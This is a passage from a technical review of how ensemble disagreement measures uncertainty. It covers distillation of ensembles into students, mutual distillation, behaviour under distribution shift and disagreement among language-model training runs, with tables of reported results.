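| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 79.43% | 81.56% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 83.18% | 82.51% | 83.36% |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.17% | 84.33% | 83.54% | 84.27% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.75% | 84.87% |

For ResNet-34, combining ten ordinary networks added 5.19 percentage points, while combining ten distilled networks added 2.03. Across the six architectures, combining distilled networks produced between 23% and 48% of the gain from combining ordinary ones.

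More accurate members have less room to disagree, but that could explain only a small part of this fall. Ensembling removed 18% of the errors made by ordinary ResNet-34s but only 8% of those made by distilled ones, so the distilled networks' errors overlapped more. Allen-Zhu and Li did not measure disagreement directly, and the accuracy gain from ensembling is only an indirect sign of it.

Less diverse ensembles were not always less accurate. The distilled ensembles of ResNet-34-2, ResNet-16-10 and ResNet-28-10 were 0.08 to 0.18 points more accurate than the original ones, although Allen-Zhu and Li write that distilled ensembles do not exceed the originals. With ResNet-34-2, distillation lowered the average member's error by 2.42 points but also reduced the gain from combining members by 2.34 points, so the two effects almost cancelled. The largest of the three accuracy differences is 18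 images out of 10,000, and each comes from one pair of ensembles, so they are best treated as ties.

Equal accuracy is also weak evidence of equally good uncertainty estimates. Ten students that agree more closely could match the original ensemble's accuracy on ordinary photographs but show less uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. This experiment did not include unfamiliar photographs.

### What a student loses by matching the average

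Distillation is mostly used to avoid running a whole ensemble. The usual method trains one student on the members' average prediction, which doesn't show whether the members agreed. The student therefore gets the same 50/50 target for the ambiguous scrawl and the unfamiliar symbol from the first section, even though every member predicts 50/50 for the scrawl and the members disagree about the symbol. The student's output still has an entropy, but it has no mutual information, because that measures disagreement between members and there is only one student.

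In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) measured what is lost by distilling an ensemble of 100 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. A single network misclassified 30.4% of the test images, and the ensemble misclassified 26.3%. A student trained to match the ensemble's average prediction misclassified 28.0%, so it kept more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

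They then used each model's uncertainty to separate CIFAR-100 images from photographs of scenes in the LSUN collection. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen LSUN image receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen CIFAR-100 image, so guessing scores 50%. The ensemble scored 88.4% with mutual information and 82.4% with the entropy of its average prediction. A single ordinary network scored 75.6% and the student 73.8%. Distillation had made the student more accurate than an ordinary network but slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

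The student's score rose to 80.6% when the researchers added CIFAR-10 photographs, labelled with the ensemble's average prediction, to its CIFAR-100 training data. Some of the loss therefore came from never showing the student how the ensemble behaved on other kinds of images. The rest of the gap to 88.4% is harder to close by training on the average prediction alone.

### Giving each member its own output

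A student can keep the members' predictions separate by having one output for each member. *Hydra* (2020) does this with a shared body and several heads. The body's layers process the input once, and each head, a small final part of the network, learns to copy one member of the teacher ensemble. One can then compare the heads' predictions and compute mutual information as for any ensemble, with little more computation than one network needs.

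Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, tested Hydra on tasks with numerical targets, using intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On Boston house prices, the teacher ensemble's intervals contained it 96.1% of the time and Hydra's 90.0%. On concrete strength, the figures were 95.2% and 91.0%. Hydra's lower coverage suggests that its heads varied less than the teachers did. Park and colleagues argue that smaller networks generally vary less than large ones and that sharing weights reduces the variation further.

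Distilling on the training images also reduces diversity. Large classifiers fit these images almost perfectly, so all the members give nearly the same output on them. Heads that copy different members therefore learn almost the same thing, even though the members may disagree widely on new images.

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, address this by changing the images slightly before distillation. They pick one teacher at random and compute the direction in which a small change to the image would most alter a random mixture of that teacher's outputs. They then move the image a tiny step in that direction and train each part of the student to match its own teacher on the altered image. The method relies on the same change affecting the other teachers in different ways. The teachers' predictions diverged much more on the altered images, whereas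 adding ordinary random noise had no such effect.

The students were BatchEnsembles, whose members make nearly identical predictions when trained in the usual way. Each student's score was the number of separately trained networks an ensemble would need to match its loss. On CIFAR-100, the teacher had four networks with 146 million parameters in total, compared with 37 million for the student.

| Training of the four-member student | Accuracy | Equivalent number of separate networks |
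|---|---|---|
| Hard labels only | 80.34% | 1.4 |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.51% | 1.6 |
| Distillation with random noise | 80.39% | 1.4 |
| Distillation with diversifying changes, scaled by confidence | 81.85% | 3.3 |
| Teacher ensemble | 82.52% | 4, by definition |

The equivalent number rises whenever the loss falls, so a better single network would raise it even without diversity. However, Nam and colleagues also compared the members' predictions on CIFAR-10 test images. Students trained with the diversifying changes differed from each other more than those trained in any other way.

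The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10, where a student distilled from eight teachers went from the equivalent of 2.4 networks to 3.1. Small students also remained far behind. One with 1.5 million parameters reached 76.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, up from 75.2% with ordinary distillation, though its calibration error fell from 0.136 to 0.027.

Disagreement among the teachers does not by itself improve the student. When the researchers instead chose image changes that pushed a teacher towards wrong answers, the CIFAR-10 student's accuracy was 93.3%, below the 94.0% from ordinary distillation. The teachers disagreed on those images, but their predictions were mostly wrong.

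### Teaching one network the distribution of predictions

A student can learn how the members' predictions are distributed instead of copying each member. Malinin and colleagues modeled these predictions with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. It has one positive number α(c) for each class c. The average prediction for class c is α(c) divided by the sum of these numbers over all classes, and a larger sum means the predictions cluster more tightly around that average.

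With two classes, the numbers 50 and 50 describe members whose predictions average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The numbers 0.5 and 0.5 give the same average but a standard deviation of 0.35, because most members' predictions are close to 0 or 1. A student that outputs these numbers can therefore distinguish the scrawl from the unfamiliar symbol. It learns by maximising the likelihood of the members' predictions, and a formula gives the mutual information from its outputs.

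On CIFAR-100, this student misclassified 27.9% of the images, about as many as the student distilled from the average. Its score for detecting scenes was 83.8%, ten points higher than the other student's. Adding CIFAR-10 photographs to the distillation data raised its score to 86.5%, close to the ensemble's 88.4%.

Added data also mattered in a simpler experiment, in which the researchers distilled an ensemble of 100 networks trained on points from three spirals. The student estimated low epistemic uncertainty in some areas far from any training point, because it was trained only on inputs where the members mostly agreed. Adding a ring of distant points, labelled with the members' predictions, removed the problem.

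A Dirichlet distribution can't take every shape that an ensemble's predictions can. If the members' predictions form two or more separate groups, the student must also cover the space between them. On unfamiliar images, students of a CIFAR-10 ensemble produced higher uncertainty estimates than the ensemble itself. This did not harm detection of those images, which depends only on how images are ranked, but it affected the probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the student's calibration error was 4.9%, compared with 1.2% for the ensemble and 9.3% for a single network.

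Gaussian distillation, the method of Park and colleagues, also captures how predictions on different inputs vary together. For a numerical target, it models each member as

f(x) = μ(x) + φ₁(x)z₁ + φ₂(x)z₂ + … + φ_q(x)z_q

The student network computes the mean μ and the functions φ₁ to φ_q. The numbers z₁ to z_q come from a standard normal distribution, and each set defines one ensemble member for all inputs.

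A student with a single z might give house A a mean of 20 and a φ of 3, and house B a mean of 15 and a φ of −1. Drawing z = 1 then produces a member that predicts 23 for A and 14 for B, and z = −1 produces one that predicts 17 and 16. Members that predict a higher value for A predict a lower value for B. Separate distributions for A and B would not capture this pattern. Training alternates between estimating which values of z fit each teacher and adjusting the student to those estimates.

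Gaussian distillation kept somewhat more of the teachers' variation than Hydra did in the tests with numerical targets. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.4% of the time for house prices and 92.9% for concrete. Park and colleagues also compared several methods on CIFAR-100:

| Model | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ensemble | 81.36% | 0.717 | 1.4% |
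| Separate small students, one per teacher | 79.29% | 1.041 | 12.9% |
| Hydra | 77.42% | 1.291 | 12.7% |
| Latent BatchEnsemble, a follow-up to Nam and colleagues' method | 79.58% | 1.011 | 13.4% |
| Dirichlet student, in a version for many classes | 67.62% | 1.236 | 7.4% |
| Gaussian distillation | 79.68% | 0.897 | 9.5% |

Gaussian distillation produced the student with the highest accuracy and the lowest cross-entropy. The Dirichlet student had a lower calibration error but misclassified almost a third of the images. All the students had calibration errors at least five times as large as the teacher ensemble's. Even the separate small students, which share no weights, had a calibration error of 12.9%, so sharing weights cannot be the main cause of the poor calibration.

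A student that closely copies an ensemble also copies its errors. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Park and colleagues used four adapters of a single pretrained language model as teachers. The ensemble had an accuracy of 75.1% and a calibration error of 17.7%. The Gaussian student's accuracy was lower, at 67.1%, but its calibration error was 9.7% and its cross-entropy was also lower than the ensemble's.

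### Networks that teach each other

In mutual or online distillation, several networks train at the same time, and each learns from the hard labels and the others' current predictions. No large teacher has to be trained first, and the individual networks often become more accurate.

Mutual distillation also makes the networks more alike, because it trains them to directly reduce the spread in Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition. At high temperatures, L_KD is close to a squared distance between predictions. If every network's target is the group's average, the total distillation loss is proportional to the sum of the squared distances from that average. Dividing this sum by the number of networks gives the spread.

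Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the correct class, and each probability moves a tenth of the way towards their average of 0.6.

| | Predictions | Average squared error | Spread | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.2200 | 0.0600 | 0.1600 |
| After | 0.87, 0.60, 0.33 | 0.2086 | 0.0486 | 0.1600 |

The average network improves, but the ensemble does not, because the average prediction is unchanged. In real training, predictions change only through the weights, so what a network learns from its peers on one image can also help it on others, and the ensemble may then improve too.

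In *Online Knowledge Distillation with Diverse Peers*, Chen, Mei and colleagues (2019) tracked diversity during such training, using networks that shared their early layers and then split into separate branches. They measured the average Euclidean distance between the predictions of each pair of branches on CIFAR-100 over 300 passes through the training data.

The distance started close to zero and rose rapidly under every method. It stayed high in branches that learned only from hard labels. Under two existing mutual distillation methods, CL-ILR and ONE, it soon fell, then rose slowly after the researchers lowered the learning rate at epoch 150. The measure does not correct for accuracy, so the distilled branches' better predictions may explain part of the difference.

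The effect on the ensemble depended on the architecture. With ResNet-32, averaging the independently trained branches gave an error of 23.7%, compared with 24.9% under ONE and 27.0% under CL-ILR, even though ONE and CL-ILR made the individual branches more accurate. With the deeper ResNet-110, all three ensembles had an error of about 20.2%.

In Chen and colleagues' own method, each network learns from a different weighted average of the group's predictions. Each network learns its weights during training, and they can favour its own prediction. An additional network, the group leader, learns from the plain average of the others' predictions and is the only one kept for use. With this method, the distance between branches stayed close to the distance between independent branches, especially for ResNet-110.

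They also tested completely separate networks on CIFAR-10. These are the percentages of images misclassified:

| Architecture | Single: independent | Single: mutual | Ensemble: independent | Ensemble: mutual | Ensemble: individual targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40-12 | 6.87 | 6.50 | 5.54 | 5.83 | 5.30 |
| ResNet-32 | 6.34 | 6.18 | 5.15 | 6.41 | 4.94 |
| VGG-16 | 6.12 | 5.94 | 5.14 | 4.99 | 4.92 |
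| ResNet-110 | 5.46 | 5.68 | 4.39 | 4.82 | 3.99 |
| WRN-20-8 | 5.27 | 5.04 | 4.76 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With WRN-20-8, mutual distillation lowered the error of single networks from 5.27% to 5.04% but raised the ensemble's error from 4.76% to 5.00%. It made the ensemble worse for four of the five architectures. The ResNet-32 result calls for some caution because that ensemble did worse than its average member, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why.

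With individual targets, the ensemble had a lower error than the independent one for every architecture, so learning from peers does not have to harm an ensemble. But different targets alone did not produce this benefit. Replacing the learned weights with random ones raised the group leader's error on CIFAR-100 from 25.6% to 28.2%, worse than the 26.4% from giving every network the same average.

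### How closely students match their teachers

All these effects depend on how much a student learns from its teacher, and Stanton and colleagues found that it often learns surprisingly little. They distilled an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks into one ResNet-56, using only the ensemble's soft labels, and measured how often the student and the ensemble chose the same class for CIFAR-100 test images. They tried many ways of varying the training images, and the highest agreement they got was 86%.

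Students trained in the same way by a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from a general improvement in accuracy rather than anything specific to the teacher.

The mismatch persisted even when the student had enough capacity to match its teacher exactly. The researchers also distilled a ResNet-20 into a student of the same architecture, which could have reached the same weights. The two agreed on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. When the student began from a mixture containing 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. With 25% or less, training ended in a different region of solutions from the teacher's. As in Fort and colleagues' experiments, the starting point determined the region, and the teacher's labels were not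 enough to move the student to another.

Students of the same teacher can therefore still differ from each other. Two students that each agree with their teacher on 86% of images could disagree with each other on as many as 28%. Stanton and colleagues did not compare students with each other, so the actual figure is unknown. Combining Allen-Zhu and Li's distilled ResNet-34 networks gave a gain of about two points, which also shows that such students are not copies of each other.

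The two sets of results are compatible. In the multi-view theory, students become alike because they all learn most of the useful features, not because they reproduce every output of one teacher. Students of two separate ensembles would therefore be nearly as similar as students of the same ensemble. This fits the finding that a student agreed closely with a teacher it had never learned from. Averaging students of different ensembles would test this explanation, since the theory implies it should gain little over averaging students of one ensemble.

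On easier tasks, a student can copy its teacher closely. With enough extra images, a small digit classifier agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test digits. Another study, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026), found that 20 varied digit classifiers had more weaknesses in common after training on one teacher's labels, although each was about as robust as before.

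Among students distilled from ensembles, the one that matched its teacher most closely was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. A close match therefore matters more to developers who distil an ensemble for its uncertainty estimates than to those who need only its labels.

### Students of language models

Even a single language model can give many different answers to the same prompt. Computing the probability of every possible answer is impractical, so the standard method is to sample one answer from the teacher and train the student on it.

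*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) distinguishes the variation within one student's answers from the differences between separately distilled students. Cui and Pei distilled the language model GPT-2 into ten copies of a smaller model using biomedical questions. Each student's answers varied less than the teacher's, because a student trained on a single sample learns from only one of the answers the teacher could have given. The students still differed from one another, and these differences stayed about the same when the teacher's sampling was more random.

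Further tests suggested that these differences came partly from the students' starting weights. Even small random changes to the weights before distillation made students diverge noticeably, although they all trained on the same answers. Twenty students with identical starting weights and training answers behaved almost alike.

Differences between students are therefore a poor measure of the teacher's uncertainty. Students in an ensemble could still disagree, but largely because of randomness in their own training. A narrower range of answers from one model is also different from lower disagreement in an ensemble, since one model's answers can vary simply because a question has many good answers.

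Distillation did not reduce diversity in every experiment. The 20 identically trained students gave slightly more varied answers than their teacher. In tests with handwritten digits, students that learned only the teacher's top label had almost the same entropy as the teacher, so distillation from hard labels does not always produce overconfident students, at least on simple classification tasks.

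Training on several sampled answers per question helped in part. With five answers instead of one, the R² between the teacher's variability and the students' rose from 0.071 to 0.138. It reached 0.152 when Cui and Pei also weighted the teacher's and the student's estimates, giving more weight to the one that varied less. The answers' average similarity to the reference answers also rose, from 0.319 to 0.365. Cui and Pei present these methods as ways to make students more consistent with each other, and proved that they do so in linear regression. In the language-model experiment, however, the variance between students rose slightly, from 0.015 to 0.017.

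## Whether disagreement signals uncertainty under distribution shift

An ensemble's disagreement can serve as a warning only if it rises on inputs unlike the training data. One argument that it should is that all the members train on the same examples, so they must make similar predictions near those examples. Elsewhere the loss does not determine their predictions, so members with different random seeds can differ.

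### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that the training data are three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and that each member is a curve of the form

f(x) = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

The last term is zero at all three training points, so the curve fits the data exactly for any value of c. Suppose c depends on the random seed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The ensemble members then agree at the training points, differ slightly between those points and differ widely beyond them.

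This happens only because training leaves c to chance. Training methods often favour some solutions over others, and a method that favours smooth curves might give every member a c close to zero. The table compares the two cases when the true function follows y = x up to x = 2 and then stays at 2.

| x | True value | Average prediction | Standard deviation of predictions if c varies by 0.1 | Standard deviation of predictions if c varies by 0.001 |
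|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.024 |

At x = 4, the average prediction is wrong by 2 whether the members vary a lot or a little. A standard deviation of 2.4 is large enough to signal that error, while one of 0.024 makes the wrong answer look certain. For disagreement to reveal the error, the data must leave the answer open and the random seed must change how the members extrapolate. Only experiments can show whether the seed does this.

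### Calibration on shifted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. They compared ensembles of ten networks with an ordinary single network, dropout, and several approximations to Bayesian inference. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's softmax inputs by a constant chosen to give good calibration on held-out data.

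For images, they used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. They trained a text classifier on newsgroup posts about ten topics and tested it on posts about ten others. A third task was to predict clicks on advertisements from 37 million records, where they simulated shift by replacing some of the category entries with random ones.

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the image corruptions grew more severe. Calibration errors were low and similar under mild corruption, but the ensembles had the lowest errors under severe corruption. In Zamyatin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, described earlier, an ensemble of four networks cut the calibration error at the highest severity by about a third. It was still poorly calibrated, with an average gap of about 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

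Good calibration on ordinary test data did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on images like the training images, but its calibration error rose steeply as the corruption became more severe. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) than no adjustment.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles did better only because they had more weights. Doubling the number of filters in the single networks improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high shift severity. This test is limited because a network with twice the filters is still much smaller than an ensemble of ten. The next section returns to the comparison with larger models. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members, although ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better.

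Other methods beat the ensembles in some tests. Variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method, gave the best probabilities on heavily rotated or shifted handwritten digits, although it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. On the advertising data, dropout did better than the ensemble once more than 60% of the category entries were random.

These results describe the ensemble's total uncertainty, and disagreement is only one part of that. Averaging can lower the ensemble's confidence below the average confidence of its members, but can never raise it above that average. For example, if one member gives 0.9 to the first of two classes and another gives 0.9 to the second, the ensemble gives 0.5 to each. But the ensemble also becomes less confident when each member becomes less confident, even if they all agree. In the same experiments, the highest entropy on photographs of house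 numbers came from a single network with temperature scaling, where there can be no disagreement. Better calibration under shift is therefore weak evidence that disagreement responds to shift.

### Holding the members' own uncertainty fixed

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two parts. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p by 1 − Σ p(c)², which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For each class, the average of the members' squared probabilities equals the square of their average plus their variance. Adding up over the classes gives

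ensemble uncertainty = average member uncertainty + variance of the members' predictions

Suppose there are two classes, and one member gives class A a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance of their probabilities is 0.04 for each class, or 0.08 in total. Adding this to the average gives the ensemble's uncertainty, 0.42.

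If unfamiliar inputs allow members' predictions to differ more, the variance should be higher on shifted data than on ordinary data, even when the members' own uncertainty is the same. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The shifted images included new photographs collected by the original procedure, photographs of the same classes from another source, and corrupted photographs.

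The variance was higher on the shifted images overall. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference almost vanished. In every case it was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

A made-up example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose that every image is either easy or hard, and that the variance depends only on which it is:

| Image | Average member uncertainty | Variance | Share of ordinary images | Share of shifted images |
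|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% | 60% |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.10 | 10% | 40% |

The average variance is 0.019 on the ordinary images and 0.046 on the shifted ones. It more than doubles because the shifted set has more hard images, although the members disagree no more about a hard shifted image than about a hard ordinary one.

Disagreement rises under shift, but in these experiments it added almost no information beyond the members' own uncertainty. It is still informative when the members' uncertainty is unavailable. The result does not establish that member uncertainty causes disagreement, since a difficult image can raise both. The comparison also concerns averages, so disagreement could still be informative about particular images.

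The test also used only shifted images from classes the networks had learned, so it does not show how ensemble members behave on new classes. Abe and colleagues limit their conclusions to neural networks, and expect many of their findings to depend on using networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

The argument that disagreement should rise away from the training data holds for an ideal method, exact Bayesian inference, which averages over all functions in proportion to how plausible the data make them. When Abe and colleagues used this method, the variance was higher away from the training data even after they controlled for observation noise. The members of a deep ensemble evidently don't vary as samples from the Bayesian posterior would. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in using an ensemble to tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

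### Detecting unfamiliar classes

Xia and Bouganis tested whether an uncertainty score could distinguish images of new classes from images of the classes used in training. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and showed them nine other collections, none of which contained any of those classes. The collections included photographs of plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise.

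The ensemble's entropy is the sum of the members' average entropy and their mutual information, so the researchers could test the total and each part. The figures below are the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where guessing would give 50.

| Score | Average over nine collections | Similar ImageNet classes | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) |
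|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 86.0 | 78.2 | 89.6 |
| Entropy of the ensemble | 88.2 | 79.7 | 91.1 |
| Average entropy of the members | 88.1 | 79.8 | 91.7 |
| Mutual information | 83.5 | 77.9 | 82.0 |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, and the gap was larger by a stricter measure. With a threshold that classifies 95% of one kind of image correctly, the error rate on the other kind was 79% for mutual information, 62% for a single network's entropy and 58% for the ensemble's entropy. On the plants and animals, mutual information's error rate was 90%.

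The explanation is that members must be individually confident to have high mutual information, as discussed in an earlier section. Unfamiliar images made each network spread its probability over many classes, which left little room for disagreement. The exception, ImageNet-O, supports this explanation. Its makers chose images that a trained network classified confidently, and on these images mutual information was the best score.

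Xia and Bouganis, much like Abe and colleagues, compared images with the same average entropy. Among these images, mutual information was similar for familiar and unfamiliar ones, though slightly higher for textures. Average entropy varied far more than mutual information, so it largely determined the ensemble's total entropy.

These results complicate the common reading of average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. Ensemble members trained on ImageNet are uncertain about a medical scan because they have never learned what it is, not because it is a random mixture of ImageNet classes. This uncertainty is epistemic, and all the members share it.

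Ensembles still detected unfamiliar images better than single networks, and diversity can explain this in another way. Each member acts as a detector that sometimes misses an unfamiliar image or raises a false alarm. If the members make these mistakes on different images, averaging their scores corrects some of the mistakes, as it does in classification. The averaged score need not measure disagreement. Xia and Bouganis confirmed this with energy, a score computed from the network's outputs before the softmax. Averaging energy over the five members raised the figure from 88.6 for one network to 90.2, the best result overall. On the similar ImageNet classes, however, energy did worse than entropy.

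In the experiment by Malinin and colleagues described in the last section, however, mutual information separated photographs of scenes from CIFAR-100 images better than the ensemble's entropy did. That ensemble had 100 members instead of five, which makes the measurement of disagreement less noisy, and its images were much smaller. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so the reason for the difference in results remains unclear. Anyone choosing between the two scores for a new application would have to test both.

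### What changing the seed leaves out

Disagreement, even if measured perfectly, reflects only what varies between the ensemble's members. The members of a deep ensemble are trained on the same data and differ only in their random seed, so their disagreement cannot directly show how the predictions would change with other training data.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* measures this missing part with the bootstrap, a statistical method that imitates the collection of new data by reweighting the existing examples at random. For CIFAR-10, the researchers created 25 reweighted versions of the training set and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each, or 625 networks in total. They then split the mutual information of all the networks:

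total = disagreement between the averages for different training sets + average disagreement between seeds within a training set

Kirsch used the same identity for ensembles of ensembles; here, the groups are the reweighted training sets. The researchers fitted straight lines to compare the two parts across test examples and did the same for an ordinary deep ensemble trained on the original data.

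| Task | Training examples | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The seed part was larger on every task, but the ratios imply that a deep ensemble captured roughly 88% of the total on CIFAR-10 and only about half on the skin lesions. The small number of lesion images probably contributed to this gap, since reweighting matters more when there are few examples. Shared pretraining may also explain part of the pattern, because it reduces the differences between seeds. The lesion classifiers all used features from one pretrained network, and the news classifiers all started from one pretrained language model.

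The total itself is incomplete. The proof that the bootstrap estimate becomes correct with enough data assumes that some setting of the network's weights gives the true probabilities and that the data determine the weights uniquely. But permutation symmetry alone gives every network many equivalent settings, and the paper acknowledges that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

Reweighting also cannot add kinds of input that nobody collected. In the earlier example of cows photographed only on grass, the reweighted sets would also show cows only on grass, so all 625 networks could make the same mistake about a cow on a beach. Both parts of the total would then be small. The experiments used ordinary test examples, so they show what deep ensembles capture within the training distribution, but not how much the ensembles miss under shift.

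For the same reason, one of the paper's suggestions needs a qualification. The paper suggests that enlarging an ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would, because most of the measured uncertainty comes from the random seed. That may be right for more data of the same kind, but it does not apply to photographs of cows on beaches, which could correct an error that no number of extra seeds would reveal.

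### Recovered and shared loss in language models

To find out how much uncertainty disagreement misses, one needs an estimate of the total. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues obtained one for language models from the loss itself. Some loss is irreducible, because even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose next. The rest is reducible, and for a well-calibrated model it measures what the model has failed to learn about the text. As an earlier section explained, it consists of the spread, which pooling recovers, and a part that all the members share:

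average member loss − irreducible loss = spread + shared part

Researchers tested public language models on web text collected in August 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. One family, Delphi, has three separate training runs at each of eleven sizes. At the largest size, 9.7 billion parameters, the average loss was 0.446 per byte in natural-log units. The best estimate of the irreducible loss was 0.317, which leaves a reducible loss of 0.129 from what the models had failed to learn. The disagreement among the runs, scaled up to estimate that of a very large ensemble, was 0.016. Disagreement therefore accounted for about 13% of the reducible loss, and the other 87% came from errors the runs shared.

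Both parts shrink as models grow, at different rates. For a model with N parameters, the spread falls roughly as N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size thus lowers it by 17% to 37%. The shared part falls roughly as N^−α, and α was larger than γ in every family:

| Family | γ (spread) | α (shared part) | Recovered fraction projected for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
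| Pythia | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Small byte-level models | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% (11–14%) |

For Delphi, the ratio of recovered to shared loss grows by about a third with each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models disagree less, as Kirsch found with wide networks, but their shared error falls even faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing fraction of their error. The projections go far beyond the sizes tested. The high figure for Qwen also comes from pairing models of two generations, which differ in training data and method as well as seed.

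The fraction depends heavily on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. It cannot exceed the lowest loss that any model has achieved on the same text, which was 0.334, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. Fitting curves to the losses of the different families gave a plausible range from 0.260 up to that limit. The effect on Delphi follows from its measured losses and spreads:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Recovered fraction at 447 million parameters | Recovered fraction at 9.7 billion parameters |
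|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

For the public model families, the fraction rises with model size unless the irreducible loss is below about 0.14 to 0.20. A loss of zero would also reverse the trend, but it is unrealistic because text is not perfectly predictable. The direction of the trend is therefore fairly certain, but its steepness is not. At the lower end of the plausible range for the irreducible loss, the fraction rises by about one percentage point when the model is more than twenty times as large.

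More training data did not make the members agree much more. In small models the researchers trained on up to 400 bytes of text per parameter, the spread changed little beyond 25. The theory behind the bootstrap estimate, however, predicts that mutual information shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. The differences between separately trained language models evidently do not behave like ordinary statistical uncertainty about weights.

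#### Disagreement and errors on individual words

An average over a whole text does not tell a user which predictions to distrust. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore tested how well spread predicts the reducible loss at individual positions in a text. The true probabilities of the next word are unknown, so they used those of a stronger model as a stand-in. They compared spread with the entropy of a single member, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. These are the results for the largest models tested in each public family:

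| Family | R² from spread | R² from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Here disagreement was a better guide than entropy, contrary to the results for unfamiliar images, probably because the tasks differ. Most ImageNet photographs have one correct label, so a network with high entropy usually lacks knowledge. Many words can follow "She opened the", so even a perfect language model would have high entropy there, and entropy alone cannot show whether a model has failed to learn something or the text simply has many plausible continuations. Disagreement can partly distinguish the two cases, because members that have all learned the right range of words will agree on it.

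This advantage did not hold in the small byte-level models, where entropy was the better predictor at every size. The test also relies on the stronger model's predictions, which can be wrong. If the stronger model makes the same mistake as the members, the test counts their shared prediction as correct, so it probably overstates the share of errors that disagreement detects.

#### Chess, music, chemistry and proofs

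The language models in this study generally disagreed more on specialised text than on web text, in some cases several times as much. The specialised text consisted of records of chess games, folk tunes in a letter notation, molecules written as strings of symbols, and mathematical proofs in the language Lean. Disagreement still fell approximately as a power of model size, though its level and rate of decline varied with the kind of text.

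This fits the expectation that members disagree more on unusual inputs, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The models may have met such text in training, and chess moves may simply be harder to predict than prose. Nobody has repeated Abe and colleagues' comparison here by matching chess and web text on the members' own uncertainty. The results also do not give the fraction of reducible loss that disagreement recovers on chess or proofs, since the irreducible loss would have to be estimated again for each. Disagreement could rise sharply while the members' shared error rises even more.

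### Abstaining and asking for help

An uncertainty estimate can help decide when a system should not act alone. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that a model with 95% confidence in a wrong class gives false assurance, while a high uncertainty estimate lets a person step in. The usual method is to set an uncertainty threshold and refer every input above it to a person.

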